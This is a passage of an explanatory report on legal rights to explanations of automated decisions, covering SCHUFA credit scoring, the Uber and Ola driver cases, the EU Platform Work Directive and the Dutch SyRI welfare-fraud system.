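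That may be a fair compromise for a formula with five inputs. In a conference talk, Blasek (2025) said that SCHUFA's old system had more than 250 criteria, and that people who asked about it got their scores and a broad account of the method, such as "logistic regression" (a standard statistical technique that turns weighted facts into a probability), but not the weights. In Blasek's example, the base score was 99.62 percent, and a report that the person had to pay for added separate values for different industries: 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks, 9988 for mail-order firms and 9986 for shops. The person could see that mail-order firms received a slightly better number than cooperative banks, but could not find out why.

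### Why a score can be a decision

The 2014 ruling rested on German law from before the GDPR. SCHUFA argued that the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions did not cover its scores either, because it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

The CJEU dealt with this argument on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the company told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so she sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

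The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. For the third condition, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. When a third party "draws strongly" on the score in this way, the score itself counts as the decision.

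The judges' main reason for ruling that SCHUFA's score could itself count as a decision was practical. If only the bank decided, the applicant would have to ask the bank for the logic behind her score, and the bank does not know it. SCHUFA does know it but would not have to explain it to her, because it had decided nothing.

The industry worried more about the ruling's second consequence, that a score that counts as a decision needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which governed scoring at the time, was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

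The CJEU also did not settle how a rejected customer should prove that a bank had drawn strongly on her score. She cannot see the bank's procedures, and for the next three years German courts disagreed about what she had to prove.

### Four appeals that SCHUFA won

The Federal Court's four judgments of 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25) concern letters that SCHUFA sent in 2023 in response to access requests. Bergmann (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Score* that a fifth case had ended in a settlement.

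*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the lead case, in which a man received a table of every score that SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months. Each score came with a rating level, a probability that he would meet his obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the types as general data such as date of birth, past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year, credit use, length of credit history and, in some circumstances, address data. The letter also gave him a base score of 20.22 percent.

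The table was hard to interpret. For inquiries by the same bank, the probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent. The letter gave no reason for the difference. The bank may have ordered different scores for different products, or his file may have changed between inquiries.

He sued for an explanation and lost at the regional court in Chemnitz. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ruled partly in his favour. It did not require SCHUFA to reveal the algorithm, but ordered it to state the weight of the criteria that influenced the score most strongly and to explain how informative his particular score was (*Aussagekraft*).

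SCHUFA appealed and won. The Federal Court agreed with Dresden that calculating the score was already a decision and that it was automated. But it also required a third condition, that the score had in fact harmed the man, which Dresden had thought irrelevant. A score affects someone significantly only when another company relies heavily on it in deciding whether to conclude, perform or end a contract. Dresden had not looked into this, so the judges overturned the parts of its rulings that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back. They also found Dresden's phrases "most strongly" and "Aussagekraft" too vague to enforce, a problem the Vienna court had also had with its own order. The claimants may now reword their requests, and Dresden must also reconsider their lawyers' fees.

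SCHUFA can no longer avoid explaining a score by arguing that the automated decision was lawful, because the right to an explanation applies whether or not it was.

### The doubt about the base score

Some claimants may learn least about the base score, the most visible number in the letter. SCHUFA told the courts that it calculates this score only to inform the person who asks and never sends it to anyone else. If that is true, the Federal Court sees no right to an explanation of the score, because no bank or shop can have refused anyone because of a number it never received.

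The Dresden court has to establish whether SCHUFA's account is correct. The logic is consistent, but its results are a little odd, because the man with the 20.22 percent score can demand reasons for scores he had never heard of until the letter came, but perhaps not for the base score SCHUFA calculated for him. If the base score uses the same data and similar weights as the others, an explanation of the other scores would tell him most of what he wants to know. The parties dispute how much each type of data affects the scores, so for now nobody outside SCHUFA can say how similar they are.

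### Who has to prove that the score was decisive

The person who wants the explanation bears the burden of proof, but the Federal Court made that burden much lighter than several appeal courts had. It relied on the principle of effectiveness, under which national procedure must not make EU rights practically impossible to use. None of the three parties involved in a refusal based on a score holds all the information.

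According to Pfitzer, the applicant therefore has to show that SCHUFA sent a score about her to a company, and that the company or an affiliate made an adverse decision about a contract around that time. The court then presumes that the score was the decisive reason, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on the presumption.

Suppose a phone company refuses a woman a contract, and her copy of her data from SCHUFA shows that the company received a score about her the day before. She only has to show that entry and the refusal. SCHUFA might answer that the company refused her because she still owed it money from an earlier contract, and would have done so whatever her score.

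SCHUFA can reasonably object that it has no more insight into the phone company than the rejected applicant has, and German courts had accepted this objection before. But SCHUFA has a business relationship with the company and can ask for its reasons, while the applicant is a stranger the company has turned down. The Federal Court expressly rejected the stricter standards of six higher regional courts (Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart). It was also not persuaded by the argument that the German Banking Act obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. A bank may have that duty and still give the score more weight than anything else.

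The presumption connects a score to a refusal or other adverse decision, so it helps only people who have received one. The Austrian customer who may once have seen fewer payment options at a mail-order shop would have trouble in Germany too, since he knows that the shop looked up his score but not what it did next.

### What SCHUFA has to explain, and why secrecy did not help it

Once an applicant has met the three conditions, the 2023 letters, which rated each type of data on a scale from "++" down to minus signs, are not enough. The Federal Court wants SCHUFA to explain the criteria behind these ratings and how it weighs the types of data against each other. SCHUFA also has to address obvious questions, such as why scores differ as widely as the man's 2.13 and 22.43 percent.

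SCHUFA objected that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. The judges rejected this as a blanket claim. Following the CJEU's ruling in the Austrian case, they held that a trade secret must be weighed against the applicant's interest, and that SCHUFA does not have to disclose its complete formula to anyone.

The Federal Court went further than the CJEU, whose answer had not addressed weighting. It now expects SCHUFA to explain more or less what its own 2014 ruling had allowed SCHUFA to keep secret. How detailed the explanation must be is still open, as Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, and the Dresden court will have to decide. SCHUFA could explain a weighting with a table of coefficients or with a general statement such as "Payment defaults count for far more than the length of your credit history". A court could accept the general statement without having to rule on secrecy.

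The judges also held that the GDPR gives people no right to be told how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. An applicant can learn how SCHUFA calculated her score from her data, but she has no right to be told whether people with that score really do fail to pay more often.

### Should people have to be refused first?

Under this ruling, someone who is merely curious or careful gets no explanation of the weights. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for netzpolitik.org, Hubrig (2026) calls this a fatal choice. Hubrig welcomes the presumption that a score caused a refusal if the refusal follows closely enough, and compares the two to lightning and thunder. But Hubrig argues that the court has reduced the right of access from a means of controlling one's own data to a tool for limiting damage after a loan or flat has been refused.

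The complaint is serious. A woman who plans to apply for a mortgage next year would benefit most from an explanation now, while she can still improve her record. Under the ruling, she would have to apply and be rejected before she could ask for one, and the failed application may leave an inquiry in her file.

The Federal Court's reading was closer to the wording of the GDPR, though, as the Austrian judges' had been in June. The right to an explanation depends on a decision, and the CJEU had held that a score counts as one only where a third party draws strongly on it. People can still use the general right of access without having been refused anything, and that is enough to discover a false entry. Hubrig may have a stronger argument under Articles 13 and 14, which require a company's notices to include information about the logic involved before it has refused anyone. The four claimants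 had relied on the right of access, so the outcome did not depend on those notices.

According to Hubrig, SCHUFA celebrated the judgments in a press release as a successful appeal. Its more substantial reply to the criticism is the new score, which people can get without being refused credit or filing a lawsuit. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks, and says it helps people prepare to talk to their bank because both sides see the same number.

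### Twelve criteria and up to 999 points

The new score has been in use since 17 March 2026. It runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA calculates it by adding up points for twelve criteria. These include payment defaults, an existing property loan, the age of the oldest bank contract, the age of the oldest credit card, time at the current address and recent inquiries by companies.

SCHUFA says it made the change because people's habits had shifted since the previous generation of scores in 2016, with more very small loans and more use of comparison websites, and because people wanted to understand and control their data. SCHUFA dropped percentages because points are easier to add up. It also replaced the separate scores for each industry with one that banks, phone companies and shops all see, so the customer in Blasek's example would now get one score instead of five.

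On the payment-default criterion, for example, a person with no default on record reportedly gets 264 points. Someone with a settled default gets 100, 135 or 152, depending on the case. If the best result on every criterion adds up to 999 points, that person's maximum score is 835, 870 or 887, respectively.

| Payment record | Points for this criterion | Points lost | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
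| No default | 264 | 0 | 999 |
| Settled default, mildest case | 152 | 112 | 887 |
| Settled default, middle case | 135 | 129 | 870 |
| Settled default, worst case | 100 | 164 | 835 |

A property loan, by comparison, is worth at most 55 points, as Bergmann reports. Even the mildest settled default therefore lowers a score by about twice as many points as the best property loan can add. A customer can now see that an old unpaid bill, even a settled one, outweighs a mortgage she has been paying off for years, which the plus and minus signs in the letters of 2023 did not show.

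The points table also shows a consumer which entry to dispute first. If a default on her file belongs to someone with the same name, correcting it is worth at least 112 points. The table does not show how long a genuine default will keep lowering her score. The Federal Court has ruled on how long SCHUFA may keep a settled default on file. According to heise online's *Credit data storage*, that period depends on the source of the information and, where applicable, on special circumstances.

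The points table for the new score cannot be a trade secret, because anyone can look it up. SCHUFA evidently accepted this. A rival can copy the twelve criteria and their points, but not SCHUFA's files on 68 million people. That weakens the claim that a credit bureau's business depends on secret weights, though it does not refute it for the old scores, because a model with more than 250 criteria may have contained more worth copying than a simple table does.

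SCHUFA plans to phase out the old scores by the end of 2028. Until then, a customer can study the new table and still lose a contract because of an old score, so the October judgments matter as much to her as the table does.

### Complaints about a score that people can add up

Three months after the launch, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) published a first look at the complaints, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). It uses case descriptions from advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers write these descriptions for especially striking cases, and the federation states that they cannot be used to estimate how often the problems occur, either among people who seek advice or in the population. The study can therefore show what goes wrong for some people, but not that the new score treats people worse than the old one did.

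Some people's ratings dropped when the system changed, even though their finances were the same. One man with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts got 695 points and felt that the score had harmed him. Another complained that the old system had raised his rating and the new one cut it sharply a day later. Both may have misunderstood what the score measures, since it predicts payment from a person's record with banks and shops, and savings are not among its known criteria. If so, the published points had not made this clear to them.

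Others understood the criteria and objected to them. People who switch banks to save fees told advisers that they lost points for it. Data protection law bars SCHUFA from using data about a contract indefinitely after it ends, so a customer who closes an old account can lose the history that earned the points. SCHUFA says it is working on a solution. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated ordinary facts of being young, such as a short time at one address and no loan history, as signs of risk.

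One ordinary dispute shows what the right to an explanation can leave unresolved. A man asked SCHUFA to correct the age of his address. SCHUFA offered to do so only if he paid for a registration certificate, and it did not tell him where it had got the date. He knew which entry to challenge and that it affected his score, as transparency is supposed to ensure, but his request for correction stalled.

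### Has publication led to manipulation?

Companies have long defended secret weights partly by arguing that people who know how a system works will manipulate it. The Dutch state made a similar argument for its welfare-fraud models. SCHUFA's table is a good test of this because it went from secret to public on a known date. There is no evidence so far that people have manipulated the score since then, but it is too early to rule this out, because the table has been public for less than nine months and loans usually take longer than that to go bad.

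Some of the criteria leave little room for cheating. SCHUFA gets its data on defaults from creditors and public registers, not from the person being scored, and people cannot change the age of their bank accounts. They are also unlikely to buy a house just to gain 55 points.

Other criteria give people a reason to change their behavior without making them any more likely to pay. Someone might keep a credit card she never uses because its age earns points, or stay with an expensive phone company to avoid another inquiry. vzbv has similar cases, in which people told advisers that they felt forced to consider the score before changing providers or signing contracts. They were not deceiving anyone, and they bore the cost themselves in higher fees. But if enough people behave this way, the age of a credit card will predict less about its holder than it did when SCHUFA chose the criterion.

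SCHUFA could test whether the table is being gamed by comparing how often people with the same score, such as 700, failed to pay before and after publication. If it is, the later group should have failed to pay more often. Only SCHUFA and its customers have the data for this.

### What published weights leave unexplained

The table shows how much each criterion counts, which is what the claimants asked the Dresden court, but not why. The 22-year-old can see that he loses points for a short credit history, but he can't check whether people like him with short histories really default more often than others his age. Under the October judgments, the GDPR does not entitle him to that information. Without it, no one can confirm or refute his complaint that the criterion is unfair to the young.

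The published table also does not show how companies use the score, because each company decides that for itself. One lender may refuse everyone below 700, and another may accept 600 at a higher interest rate. A customer with 695 points does not know whether five more would have got her the loan. The counterfactual explanation that the CJEU suggested in the Austrian case requires both SCHUFA's table and the company's threshold, which the company may regard as its own secret. vzbv raises the same point in its first question to the legislature, asking how people are to learn what effect the score had on whether they got a loan or a phone contract.

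A score calculated from the table is only as reliable as the entries it is based on. The advice centres recorded unanswered letters and standard replies, which would be problems under any formula.

### Section 37a

Since 20 November 2026 Germany has had a new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. The legislature passed it as part of the law implementing the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. It is meant to end the uncertainty that followed the CJEU's 2023 judgment by giving scores a basis in national law that satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR, since section 31 may not have provided one.

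The legislation took two attempts, as the first draft, from 2024, stalled when the governing coalition collapsed. That draft would have given people a right to know, on request, which of their data and criteria a score used, how much the most influential ones counted, and the *Aussagekraft* (informative value) of the individual score. The Dresden court's 2025 order closely resembles that list. The Federal Court found that the GDPR does not grant all of it, but its reasoning does not prevent a legislature from granting more.

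The second attempt ran into opposition over which data scores may use. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, supported the aim of legal certainty but thought the February 2026 version failed to achieve it. It objected in particular to an absolute ban on using address data. Consumer groups have long wanted such a ban because an address can serve as a proxy for income or origin. The scope of the ban matters a lot to SCHUFA because one of the twelve criteria in its new score is how long someone has lived at their address. This is still information about the address, even though it does not reveal where the person lives.

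SCHUFA supported the new section. In its entry in the Lobbyregister (2026), the parliament's public register of lobbyists, it describes section 37a as a secure legal framework that keeps and extends the consumer protections of section 31. It asked for two changes, including a six-month transition period for the new requirements and transparency duties.

vzbv expects the section to strengthen people's position on transparency and on the kind of data that scores may use, though they will still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR. This division could matter for the people Hubrig has in mind. If German courts tie the new duties to the creation of a score, a person can ask about the weights before applying for anything. If they read the section together with Article 15 as the Federal Court has just interpreted it, she may again need a refusal first. vzbv also asks whether the section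 reliably covers every score that a company buys in from outside, which it considers unresolved. Other credit bureaus have no points table on their websites that would make the question less urgent.

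## Explanations for Uber and Ola drivers and the anti-fraud objection

Software makes many more decisions about a ride-hailing driver than about a credit applicant. It offers or withholds each trip, sets the fare, and can suspend the driver's account. In April 2023, nearly two years before the CJEU ruled on the Austrian credit score, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided what Uber and its competitor Ola had to tell drivers about such decisions. Both companies argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets, and Uber also argued that they would help fraudsters.

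### What the drivers asked for

Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam because both companies ran their services through Dutch subsidiaries. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps platform workers obtain their data, brought three cases in support of members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and a driver in Portugal. Four drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. Six others wanted data and explanations from Uber, and three wanted them from Ola.

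The six Uber drivers asked how Uber calculated their average ratings. They also asked about "batched matching", the system that pairs passengers with drivers, and "upfront pricing", which fixes the price of a trip in advance. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, Uber had sent them only a general description of their data as a PDF. The Ola drivers asked how Ola allocated trips, and about the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it kept on each of them.

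Besides correcting errors, the drivers wanted to prove that they were employees, and they argued that the degree of algorithmic control over their work mattered for this (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The GDPR allows requests made for that purpose, though the Commission's proposed change to Article 12 would give a company grounds to call them abusive.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court granted little of what the six Uber drivers had requested. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber had to disclose anonymised data behind their ratings. The judges refused the requests about internal driver profiles, tags, passenger reports, driving behaviour and upfront pricing, either because the requests were too imprecise or because disclosure would have violated passengers' privacy. The drivers appealed.

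### When human review is only nominal

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by having an employee approve what the software proposes. Under European regulators' guidelines, that employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

Uber told the four drivers that it had permanently closed their accounts, but three of the messages did not say what the driver had done. In court, Uber maintained that people had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, Uber said that software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then examined the case. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider other facts. However, its privacy notice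 had given the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making.

The court held that Uber had not shown the employees' role to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained the qualifications or knowledge of the reviewers in Kraków, and nobody had contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator, the judges also had no examples or figures of cases where the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

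The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible, and the message had described the behaviour at issue. The result is understandable because the driver knew the accusation and had been able to answer it.

The finding about the other three rests on what Uber failed to prove. The judges did not observe the risk team's work, and a company with the same procedure might have won if it had kept records of how often its reviewers overruled the software. Uber said afterwards that the court had overlooked its "robust processes", that the previous court had accepted its account of human review, and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whose accounts it closed between 2018 and 2020.

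### Item by item

The Court of Appeal also treated several routine decisions as automated. Pricing was the hardest to classify because the price of one trip rarely matters much to anybody, but the judges looked at the pricing system as a whole. Uber applies it to every passenger a driver carries, so the prices are "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", and together they determine the driver's income.

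| Request | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Account closures, three Uber drivers | Automated, because the human review was not shown to be real. Uber had to explain the logic |
| Account closure, one Uber driver | Not shown to be automated, because of the interview. Request refused |
| Trip allocation, Uber and Ola | Automated, with significant effects. Both had to explain it |
| Uber's upfront pricing | Automated, with significant effects in total. Uber had to explain it |
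| Uber's driver ratings | Automated. Uber had to explain how it used them |
| Ola's fraud scores and earning profiles | Automated. Ola had to explain how it used them |
| Uber's internal driver profiles and tags | Personal data, which Uber had to disclose |
| Copies of data as PDF files | Not a "machine-readable" format, so not enough where drivers have a right to take their data elsewhere |

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) annotates all three rulings. According to the annotation, the companies had to state the factors they took into account and the weight of each at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision, but did not have to disclose the algorithm. Germany's Federal Court required something similar of SCHUFA in 2026.

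Metikoš, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, was less happy with the scope of the rulings. The court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that fall under Article 22. If an employee really makes the decision but relies heavily on a score, the driver cannot demand an explanation of the score. Metikoš argues that the wording of the GDPR also permits a broader reading, and points to a 2020 case in which the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation although the decision in question was not fully automated. He hoped this reading would prevail, but so far it hasn't, and in June 2026 Austria's own Supreme Administrative Court also tied the right to a specific automated decision.

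### Why the anti-fraud objection failed

Uber argued that its fraud checks were a trade secret and that disclosing them would help drivers evade them and competitors copy them. The court rejected this argument for two reasons.

It noted that Article 15(4) of the GDPR limits only the right to a copy, not the right to information about automated decisions. That reason is now weaker, because the CJEU accepted in the Austrian case that courts may also weigh trade secrets against the right to an explanation of the logic.

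The court's other reason still stands. Dutch law allows a company to refuse an access request where this is necessary and proportionate to protect others. Uber and Ola had refused completely, and neither had shown that this was necessary. A partial explanation would have protected their secrets well enough. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, says the court held that trade secrets can never justify withholding relevant information. This overstates the ruling, since the court left room for withholding some of that information.

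Suppose Uber tells a driver that its software flagged four of his trips on a certain day as unnecessary detours. This tells him nothing new about his own driving, but it lets him answer that a bridge was closed. If Uber also disclosed how many extra kilometres trigger a flag, dishonest drivers could stay just below the limit. The court's standard requires Uber to tell drivers what conduct it flagged, but not the thresholds for flagging it. Uber's blanket defence treated both disclosures as equally dangerous, although three of the drivers had not even been told what conduct was flagged.

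### The penalty for non-compliance

The Court of Appeal gave Uber one month from service of the access order to comply or face a penalty. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given meaningful information about its decisions to two of the drivers whose accounts it had closed, one from Britain and one from Portugal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* gives the daily rate for further delay as €4,000. At that rate, €584,000 corresponds to 146 days, so the delay would have started around mid-May. The union also reports that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to its own advantage. Eurofound's entry lists the penalty as the only later development, with no appeal or settlement.

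The dispute has since moved from explanations to the decisions themselves. In a 2026 collective action, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaches the prohibition in Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating trips. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to change how it makes these decisions, even if it explained them fully.

### What a regulator can establish

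More than 170 French drivers instead went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' first decision on the complaint, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (11 December 2023), fined Uber €10 million over transparency. Uber had given drivers guidance notes only in English and had answered access requests in a format that was hard to use. The request form was "located deep within the app and spread across various menus", according to the authority, as quoted by SecurityWeek. According to CNIL's *UBER*, Uber's privacy statement was also incomplete about data transfers outside the EU and did not specify how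 long Uber kept drivers' data.

An individual driver can see that a document is in English and that a form is hard to find, but he cannot easily tell whether other drivers have the same trouble, which countries his data go to or when Uber deletes them. A court deciding his own request has little reason to ask. The authority could examine the process for all drivers.

Uber replied that the authority had dismissed most of the drivers' claims and found a few "low impact" issues, which Uber had fixed, as The Star's *Dutch watchdog fines Uber 10 million euros over privacy regulations infringement* (2024) reports. The same complaint later led to two much larger fines, €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States and €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. Uber is contesting all three fines.

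The 2026 decision covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as apparently taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The systems also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and closed the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. This finding is stronger than the Court of Appeal's, which concerned permanent closures for fraud and rested on Uber's lack of proof. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that Uber has stopped the violations.

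Uber disputes much of this. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent closures. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and all suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is a poor guide to the total number of drivers affected, though a driver acting alone would never have learned even that much.

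Complaining to the regulator also has drawbacks. The drivers filed their complaint in 2020 but got a decision on deactivations six years later, and it could still be overturned on appeal. A fine goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation have to sue. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action.

The authority has also been working on general standards. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists a 2025 draft that would require human reviewers to have real power to overrule an algorithm, and an April 2026 draft on explanations, including how far trade secrets may limit them.

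### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives people who work through apps information rights covering decisions that software takes or "supports", even if a human genuinely reviewed them. An Uber driver could therefore demand an explanation if a risk team closed their account on the software's advice, which closes the gap that Metikoš criticised. The directive also requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close an account.

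Article 9 lists what platforms must disclose. For monitoring systems, this includes the data they collect, the purpose and the recipients. For decision-making systems, it includes the kinds of decisions, the main parameters and their relative importance, how a person's data or behaviour affect the result, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. The level of detail depends on who receives the information.

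| Recipient | Information | When |
|---|---|---|
| Each person working through the platform | A concise account of the systems that directly affect them, and full details if they ask | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Full details of all relevant systems, and the platform's data protection impact assessment | Before the platform introduces or changes a system, and on request |
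| National authorities | Full details of all relevant systems | On request |

Article 11 requires a platform that restricts, suspends or closes a person's account to give them written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The person can then ask for a review, and the platform must give a substantiated reply within two weeks. The three Uber drivers received neither reasons nor a review.

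Representatives may also need help understanding a technical description. Article 13 lets them choose an expert when the platform consults them about introducing or substantially changing an automated system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. This partly solves a problem in the Austrian credit case, where the judge needed a professor to work out what the agency should disclose. An expert working for many drivers can also compare their records, which a single driver cannot do.

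Article 13 gives the right to a paid expert to representatives of platform workers, meaning people with an employment relationship, but not to representatives of the self-employed. Representatives of the self-employed can obtain information about the systems insofar as they act to protect personal data. Because a driver's legal status affects transparency in this way, the directive presumes employment where the facts show that a platform controls the work, and the platform must prove otherwise.

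### How the directive protects business secrets

Article 9 contains no exception for trade secrets. It does not require a platform to disclose its source code or exact formula, but the platform must name the main parameters even if it considers them confidential. It must also state its grounds for suspension. EU legislators therefore did not accept that naming these grounds would help fraudsters too much, though a platform can still argue about how much detail it must give.

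When a platform consults representatives about a new system, the directive applies the rules of a 2002 EU law on informing and consulting employees. Representatives and their experts must not pass on information they receive in confidence, so they may see material that no outsider can check and be unable to tell the drivers what they found. In specific cases, an employer may also withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business, subject to review by a court or authority. In litigation, courts can order a platform to hand over relevant confidential evidence, and must be able to protect it.

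### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*) reports that only four did so in time. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*) also lists Lithuania. About half of the other countries were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its own.

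A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so a driver in Paris has only the GDPR to use against Uber until France passes a law implementing Article 11. Even then, the directive will not help drivers in Britain, who made up most of the claimants in 2023, because it covers only work done in the EU.

### The platforms' objections and the replies

Farrar, the director of Worker Info Exchange, rejects the platforms' secrecy arguments entirely. He says that they use trade secrets to hide "the controlling hand of an employment relationship in clandestine algorithms", and that they automated dismissals to save money and avoid their responsibilities as employers. This motive is plausible because the drivers aim to prove employment, but the rulings do not establish it. The platforms could have a real fraud problem and also benefit from keeping their methods of control out of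 court.

Platforms also defend the self-employed model, mainly for its flexibility. Simet and Bacciarelli reply that many of the 43 million people who work through apps in the EU earn less than the minimum wage, have no sick pay and can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their account. No government voted against the directive in October 2024, and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's personal blog post *Zero for 27* (2026). Unions now worry about how countries will implement the directive. Stawiska reports that they have warned that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws.

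Some harm may be hard to see even under the new rules. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who stay available for months while invitations from clients dwindle. Because nobody has suspended them, no platform owes them written reasons. They can ask what determines their ranking, and the Amsterdam court's reasoning about pricing suggests that many small decisions can add up to a significant one. To show that they lost work because of their ranking rather than a fall in demand, they would need to compare themselves with other freelancers, and only the platform holds those records.

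## Dutch welfare-fraud models kept secret to prevent evasion

Uber lost its anti-fraud argument in Amsterdam partly because it had refused to explain anything at all. A few years earlier, the Dutch state had linked government files to find people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. It would not tell those people, or the judges who reviewed the law that allowed this, what its software looked for. Like Uber, it argued that disclosure would help people evade detection.

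The argument that secrecy prevents evasion is sometimes right. How often depends on which data the software uses, and outsiders learned those details only when Rotterdam gave journalists a similar model.

### How SyRI selected people

The state's system was SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (risk indication system). The Hague District Court described how it worked in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that struck down the law behind it.

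SyRI grew out of earlier data matching. In a project that began in 2005, officials checked welfare recipients' living situations in 65 municipalities against water companies' consumption figures, presumably because a home that uses hardly any water may be empty. From 2014 an act of parliament and a decree governed the practice and allowed 17 categories of data: work, fines and other sanctions, tax, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, business activity, housing, identity, civic integration, compliance with the law, student finance, pensions, duties to return to work, debts, benefits and subsidies, permits, and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out.

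A project went through six stages:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax office, asked the minister for social affairs to run it. They had to state its aim, the data each would supply, and the risk model and indicators they wanted to use.
2. A national steering group advised the minister, who announced the start in the Government Gazette.
3. A separate agency, the Inlichtingenbureau, combined the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the risk model on the result.
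4. The agency decoded the records that the model had flagged and sent them to the ministry.
5. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate examined these records and decided who was worth investigating.
6. The minister sent a risk report on each of those people to the bodies that had requested the project, and to the police or prosecutors if they asked for it. The report could stay in a register for two years.

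The risk model assigned points for indicators, which were facts that made some circumstance plausible. Unlikely indicators were worth more points. Anyone whose total reached a fixed cut-off became a potential hit.

The state did not disclose SyRI's indicators, the data used in each project or the evidence that the model worked. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that there was a risk report about them, though they could ask to see the register. The campaign group Bij Voorbaat Verdacht ("suspected from the outset") requested the criteria under freedom-of-information law. According to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*, the ministry replied that lawbreakers "would know exactly on which stored data they would have to concentrate".

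The government had already disclosed some of this information. Its papers for parliament mentioned a benefit recipient whose bank balance had risen sharply within a year, and a person with several lock-up garages who had registered several vehicles in a short time. It also announced each project in advance, so residents of a neighbourhood could learn that a check was coming, but not what it would look for or whether it had singled them out.

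### What the judges could not check

A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union confederation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life and permits interference only where it is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to its aim.

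The judges accepted the aim of fighting fraud and agreed that there was a pressing need to act. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between half a billion and a billion euros, and the claimants did not contest these figures. The judges also held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective.

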